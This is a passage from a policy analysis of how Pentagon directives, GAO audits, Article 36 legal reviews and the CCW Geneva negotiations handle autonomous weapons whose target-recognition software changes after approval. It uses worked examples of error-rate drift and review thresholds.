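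The directive's reference to "critical safety features", which it doesn't define, is also too narrow for a recogniser that learns. A boundary that keeps a munition inside its permitted area clearly counts, but accuracy in telling tractors from tanks may not. A nightly update could therefore pass every check on the boundary and still make the munition more likely to attack farmers.

A changed weapon needs new senior reviews only if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. Comparing it with the approved weapon, rather than its previous version, is the right way to catch slow drift. But each step may look too small to report, and the directive gives no figure for a substantial difference. The reviewers could set numerical limits on change in their approval. For instance, they could treat the weapon as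 new if its detector's threshold falls below 0.85 or rises above 0.95.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of 5 December, a search of public sources had found no reissued directive. The department may have written one without releasing it, but the latest public version is from 2023.

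The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for rapid deployment, but it also requires rigorous testing and AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A robust system maintains its performance even outside its intended operating conditions. This is hard to test because testers would have to decide which unintended conditions to include. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct, so a weapon that learned while out of contact might not qualify.

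The memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to "materially modify" a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer couldn't, for example, quietly send new weights to a fleet of drones. But the rule covers only changes made by companies and adversaries, so it leaves the same gap as the directive for a weapon that rewrites its own settings.

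*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The previous update took more than ten years. Annual revision would let officials add a rule on learning as soon as they knew what it should require. The rules could also change during a weapon's development, so that reviewers judge the weapon by one version before development and another before fielding.

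The memorandum separately ordered standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security. These were due for White House review by 3 October and would be published only "where appropriate". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, considers such methods essential, arguing that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. He notes that the memorandum brings testing inside the national security agencies, whereas the Biden administration had sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests.

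Military testers have better access to secret tactics and realistic targets than a civilian body does. But if the methods and results are classified, few people outside could notice a mistake such as quoting the winning software candidate's inflated score. Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law and pay for independent evaluation. A Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

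### Manuals and software guidance

The directive leaves most of the detail about testing to other documents. DoD Manual 5000.101 covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a 2025 guidebook covers the earlier developmental tests, which take place while engineers are still changing the design. The decision to field a learning system still falls under the directive.

The Pentagon's chief information officer also signed new rules on using AI to write software, titled "Accelerated Mission Software", on 31 August, and they took effect on 8 September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The rules could matter for evolved software, because using a language model to rewrite a weapon's guidance program over many generations is a form of AI-assisted development. But they concern how developers produce code, not what a weapon does to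 its own code after release.

JSP 936 is the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by its responsible AI senior officers, reviews progress since 2024 and the move from policy to practice. If a British weapon learned in use, officials would have to decide, as American officials would, whether to approve each version or approve the learning process once.

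### How the rules work in practice

Ten AI projects offer a rare view of what happens inside the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed an official from each and published the results on 14 October 2026. The projects identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions, among other tasks. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives these figures:

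| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way a directive is. They include real-time monitoring, which would matter more for a learning weapon than for any other kind because people would rely on it to find out that the weapon had changed for the worse. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that go through senior review to have a monitoring system before they are fielded. An official who doesn't know whether a project will have such a system has not necessarily broken a rule, since some of the projects were at an early stage and not all of them are weapons.

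The ten projects are also a small part of the more than 300 that the Pentagon is building with AI. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Finding risks is part of an official's job, so the fact that six officials identified some is not evidence of bad practice. The other four may have had safer projects, or may not have looked for risks yet.

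The Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI regulation and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

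The operational test office has a similar problem, and the directive depends on it more heavily because its director decides which tests a changed weapon needs. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes a GAO report of 30 June 2026 on the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons, which skips some of the usual steps. In February, the test office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered large staff cuts at the office in May 2025, but these may not be the only cause of the low coverage. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes, which suggests that its coverage was already considered thin.

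The directive's testing rules still apply to any autonomous weapons among the other 95 or so programmes, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them or which office oversees them. The armed services test these weapons themselves. They have plenty of expertise, but they also want the weapons, and there may be nobody independent watching for a new operating state.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found fault with the Defense Department's testing policies as well as its resources. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO found that the policies did not fully reflect four leading practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly as the design develops, gathering users' comments throughout, and using digital twins and threads. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep matched to a real system, and a digital thread is a connected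 record of the system's data from design to use. GAO made 13 recommendations.

These practices suit weapons that learn well, though they weren't designed for them. If each of a hundred vehicles had a digital twin that received its new parameters every night, testers could examine all hundred versions without recalling any vehicles. The twins would be useless for a munition that had lost contact, and any error in the simulator would appear in every twin.

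GAO has been recommending changes to the underlying policies since 2022. In its annual weapons assessment of July 2026, it found that most of the programmes it reviewed, including newer ones, still did not fully follow leading practices.

### The dispute over speed

Officials who want faster approval argue that delay is dangerous. In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth said that moving too slowly on military AI posed a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". In October he issued a directive to speed up the acquisition of defences against drones. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The following month, Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for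 such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

They have a good case when the existing defence is poor. Suppose a base faces 100 attacking drones a month and its gun misses ten of them. An update should reduce this to five, so each month of testing lets five more drones through. But the update might contain a serious fault that makes the gun miss 60. If the chance of such a fault is q, installing the update untested is better on average as long as:

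5 × (1 − q) + 60 × q < 10, so q < 5/55, or about 9%

But there is usually an option between no tests and months of tests. Ten trials in one day would nearly settle whether the gun is faulty. A faulty gun that misses 60% of drones has only about a 1% chance of missing two or fewer out of ten, while a good one that misses 5% has about a 99% chance. A one-day delay would let through fewer than 0.2 more drones on average.

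Long tests are instead meant to find rare but terrible errors. If the update also made the gun fire at a friendly helicopter once in 1,000 engagements, a day of trials would almost certainly not reveal it, and ruling it out would take about ten months. The argument that slow testing leads to deaths is therefore much stronger for updates that improve how often a weapon hits drones than for updates that change how it decides what is a drone. Rules that approved the first kind quickly and held back the second would address much of the complaint about bureaucracy.

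Critics reply that the Pentagon is fielding weapons faster than it can gather evidence about them. The test office's coverage of fast-track programmes supports them, though it doesn't show that any particular weapon is unsafe. The GAO partly agrees with the officials, since it also wants weapons to reach troops sooner. Acquisition programmes told the GAO that problems discovered in testing had contributed to delays. Finding a fault late is slow and expensive, but so is fielding a weapon that still has it. The GAO argues that better policies could let testers help programmes avoid problems instead of reacting to them, which would speed up delivery.

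The pressure to field autonomous weapons is growing. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to reach initial operating capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo describes a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. The one-page memo's milestones include nominating a commander and settling career fields for robotics specialists. The deadline applies to the command, not to any particular weapon. A weapon that began trials on the day of the memo, at ten a day, could complete 2,995 clean runs about five days before the deadline if its software never changed.

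## Legal review and international rules on weapons that learn

The Pentagon can revise its directive or waive parts of it, but no defence ministry can waive the laws of war. Those laws were not written with learning software in mind, but they affect it because they require an attacker to know roughly what an attack will do before launching it.

### Why the law needs predictable weapons

An attacker must direct attacks at military targets, must not launch an attack expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. Each duty requires the attacker to predict what the attack will do. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules, also forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires.

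Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a road where it will see about 20 civilian vehicles. In tests, it mistook 0.1% of such vehicles for targets. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The commander can weigh that risk against the military value of the attack, or reduce it by attacking when there is less traffic. But if the munition has kept learning since the tests and now mistakes 0.6% of civilian vehicles for targets, the chance is about 11%, and a commander who relies on the tests in good faith will underestimate it.

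The law allows some uncertainty about a weapon's effects. For example, gunners may fire artillery shells that scatter if they know how widely the shells scatter. The law also doesn't require anyone to understand a weapon's code, so an evolved program that nobody can read could be lawful to use if tests had established its effects and its developers had then stopped it from changing. The acceptable amount of uncertainty depends on where the weapon is used, so a munition that is lawful over empty desert may be unlawful over a town.

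In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war, called on governments to explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It repeated the point in 2026 to the government experts who discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged them to keep a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit, and a draft requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the ICRC's view, these provisions put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

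"Explainable" would be the hardest of these words for an evolved program to satisfy, and it was contested. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, records the chair acknowledging that some delegations did not regard such words as agreed terms in the laws of war. He kept the paragraph and added clarifications.

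The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again when the weapon strikes. The limit would also help with weapons that learn. Colijn and Podar imagined a self-adapting weapon that moved from logistical targets to civilian bridges and power plants, which are not military by nature. But designers would have to prevent the learning process from altering the limit, and the weapon would still need to recognise military objects.

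A ban on unpredictable weapons is awkward because it depends on what the users know. If a weapon changes slowly and nobody notices, it seems predictable until it attacks the wrong vehicle, so somebody has to check it for changes.

### The weapon reviewed and the weapon used

Article 36 of the protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers usually carry out this review with help from engineers. The protocol sets no procedure, and no outside body checks the result. The United States and Turkey are not parties, although the United States conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

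The lawyers examine a weapon's design, test results and intended use. Their conclusion can remain sound for years for a missile whose software is fixed, but soldiers may be firing a different version of a self-modifying weapon within months of its approval. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons and does not specify when a changed weapon becomes a new one. A 2006 ICRC guide to these reviews recommends another review if a weapon changes after passing its first. That works well for a new warhead, which is introduced on a known, documented date, but recognition software that adjusts itself after every flight has no single date of change to prompt another review.

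Networks make it even harder to tell which weapon the lawyers reviewed. The report that the Geneva experts adopted in September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that a sensor may find a target, a second component confirm it and a third attack, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. It may therefore be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. Components that are not weapons themselves might then need Article 36 reviews, and Sari finds it unclear whether governments intended this. If the definition does cover such networks, a drone with frozen software could still become a different weapon when a distant sensor that supplies its targets learns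 something.

### Slow change and the proposed answers

Governments and lawyers have several ways to deal with a weapon that changes after its review. A useful test for each is a change too small to notice on any one day. Suppose the munition's recogniser mistakes 0.1% of civilian vehicles for targets at the time of its review, and learning raises that rate by a hundredth of its current value every day:

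| Days since the review | Error rate | Increase since the previous day | Increase since the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.110% | 1% | 10% |
| 30 | 0.135% | 1% | 35% |
| 90 | 0.245% | 1% | 145% |
| 180 | 0.600% | 1% | 500% |

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva experts' working draft, asks states to review a weapon again after modifications that have a "significant impact" on how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This test sensibly depends on the impact of a change rather than the amount of code involved, but the draft doesn't say which earlier version to compare against. Suppose a munition's anticipated effects grow by about 1% a day and officials treat a 10% increase as significant. Comparing each version with the previous day's would never trigger another review, while comparing it with the version the lawyers approved would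 trigger one on day 10.

Even then, a lawyer who asks only whether each version is much worse than the last approved one could miss a large overall decline. If each approved version becomes the new baseline, there will be 18 reviews in 180 days, and the lawyer could approve all 18 while the error rate rises sixfold. In each review, the lawyer has to decide whether the current version is lawful.

Testers also have to detect the increase, and for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a known rate of 0.1% to 0.11%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 640,000 fresh pictures of civilian vehicles. They can use fewer by running the old and new versions on the same pictures, but this requires a copy of the weapon's current software.

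Lawyers could **review the learning process**. They would examine the rule by which the weapon learns, the data it learns from and the limits on what it can change, and then ask whether the process could produce a version that would be unlawful to use. The daily changes would need no further reviews, because the review on day 0 would already cover the weapon of day 180. In the example, the lawyers would find that nothing stops the error rate from rising, and would refuse approval or demand a limit.

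A direct limit on the error rate won't work, because the munition cannot identify in the field which of its targets were civilian. The limit has to apply to something measurable. For instance, if every evening the munition discards what it has learned, its error rate never exceeds 0.101%, but it loses most of the benefit of learning. Limiting the range of a single threshold would keep more of that benefit. For a large network, the lawyers would have to rely on tests of whole missions, and their opinion would be only as reliable as those tests.

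**A ban on learning in use** is the easiest rule to understand, and it keeps the munition at the version that passed review. But it does not stop people from retraining the recogniser every night. If each update makes the error rate 1% worse, the result is the same table, even though an official approved every update. Updates made by people need to be compared with the reviewed version just as much as changes the weapon makes itself.

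A complete ban on learning in weapons would also cover autopilots that adapt to damage, where the case for learning is strongest. Governments could avoid this by banning learning only in target selection. Other states would find either ban hard to verify, because a munition that learns can look identical to one that doesn't. A weapon whose software is frozen can still become less accurate as operating conditions change, and no change in the weapon would prompt another review.

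### China's "evolution" criterion

China was one of the first governments to make learning part of a proposed rule. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, the absence of human control throughout a task, the lack of any means to stop the weapon, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution". A weapon evolves, in China's sense, if it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities in a way "exceeding human expectations". The criterion does not depend on how developers made the software, so a program produced by artificial evolution and then frozen would not meet it.

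That month China also supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Critics objected that its description covered almost nothing, because a weapon would need all five characteristics at once. Some lethal examples show why:

| Weapon | Learns beyond expectations | Impossible to stop | Kills regardless of conditions | Meets all the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
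| Learning munition with a working abort signal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning munition with no radio that usually finds tanks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Landmine on a farm track | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The objection is strong. Few armed forces would want a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills regardless of circumstances, and existing rules against indiscriminate attacks already forbid using one. A manufacturer could also add an off switch to a learning weapon so that it no longer fits the description. China kept similar criteria in a 2022 paper that separated unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

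The evolution criterion would be more useful by itself, but it would miss the munition in the example, which gains no new function and only becomes slightly worse at an old one. The criterion also depends on what people expect, so a developer who wrote in advance that the error rate might rise sixfold could argue that nothing had exceeded expectations.

### One clause in the Geneva talks

Under the Geneva experts' draft of December 2025, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Unlike China's criterion, this clause applies to weapons that an operator can stop and that usually hit the right target.

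But the draft does not define mission parameters. Elsewhere it lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a natural reading is that the parameters are limits of this kind. On that reading, a munition ordered to attack military vehicles within a certain box until six o'clock could lower its detection threshold every day without changing its parameters. Its orders would still be to attack military vehicles, but it would mistake more tractors for them. "Human intervention" might also mean anything from a full review to one tap on a screen.

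Observers raised a different problem on 28 January 2026, when the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, consulted organisations and states outside the treaty. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns Over Elements*, Acheson (2026) reports some concern about the language on machine learning, including the word "significantly". A few participants noted that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after changes. Others complained that the draft only recommended legal reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a new treaty, pointed out in March that Article 36 already requires these reviews.

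The objection to "significantly" is sound, because the word permits any number of insignificant changes. The clause doesn't require anyone to add them up.

By the final session, the clause had become part of a paragraph on human control. Human Rights Watch urged states in its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to keep the paragraph's assurance that "only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters". This summary is stricter than the December text because it has no exception for small changes. It also mentions target parameters, which could include a detector's threshold.

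The qualifying word was still in dispute that week. According to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico shared the concern of Belgium and others about "substantial" when it discussed legal reviews on 2 September. The next day the chair circulated a new draft that used "material" throughout. He said that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. He also described the changes to subparagraph 37D as mainly stylistic. Judging by its position in the text, 37D was the mission-parameters clause.

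Lawyers already use "material" for changes that would affect a decision. The word is arguably better than "significantly" because it directs attention to consequences, but it also leaves open which version of the software to compare against. If errors increase by 1% a day, no single day's change is material, but the accumulated change plainly is once it reaches 500%.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, and the clause appears to have survived as paragraph 36D. It is less certain whether the clause kept the word "material", because the text kept changing until the end. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

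Shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated that it understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, as long as a person had approved the mission parameters beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript. This is reasonable for navigation, because an autopilot that learns to cope with a damaged wing does not change whom the weapon attacks. But Turkey's reading also covers other functions, and its statement did not mention learning. If an operator has authorised attacks on military vehicles, target-recognition software that keeps revising what it accepts as a military vehicle could also be working within the approved parameters.

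Turkey added that references to human control do not require constant, direct control, and that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It also said the report created no new legal duties, which is hard to dispute, since the experts' mandate was to formulate elements of a possible instrument, not to negotiate a treaty.

At the same meeting, the chair recorded an understanding that the report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A surveillance drone armed for use under an operator's control might therefore fall outside the description at first, but could come under it after learning to choose and attack targets by itself, even if its makers never planned this.

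### Two more years of talks

The report went to the treaty's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Many states had hoped the conference would open negotiations on a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted more than 70 that regarded the experts' elements as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the September text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation.

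The conference instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Once the drafting is complete, the states are to decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

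The legal news service Jurist describes the positions behind this compromise. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and had said in September that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Switzerland defended the outcome as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks.

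Thöni expects the new work to determine which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow under regulation. The experts could use it to decide what counts as mission parameters and to require a comparison with the version that passed legal review. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so one government could block a binding rule in 2028.
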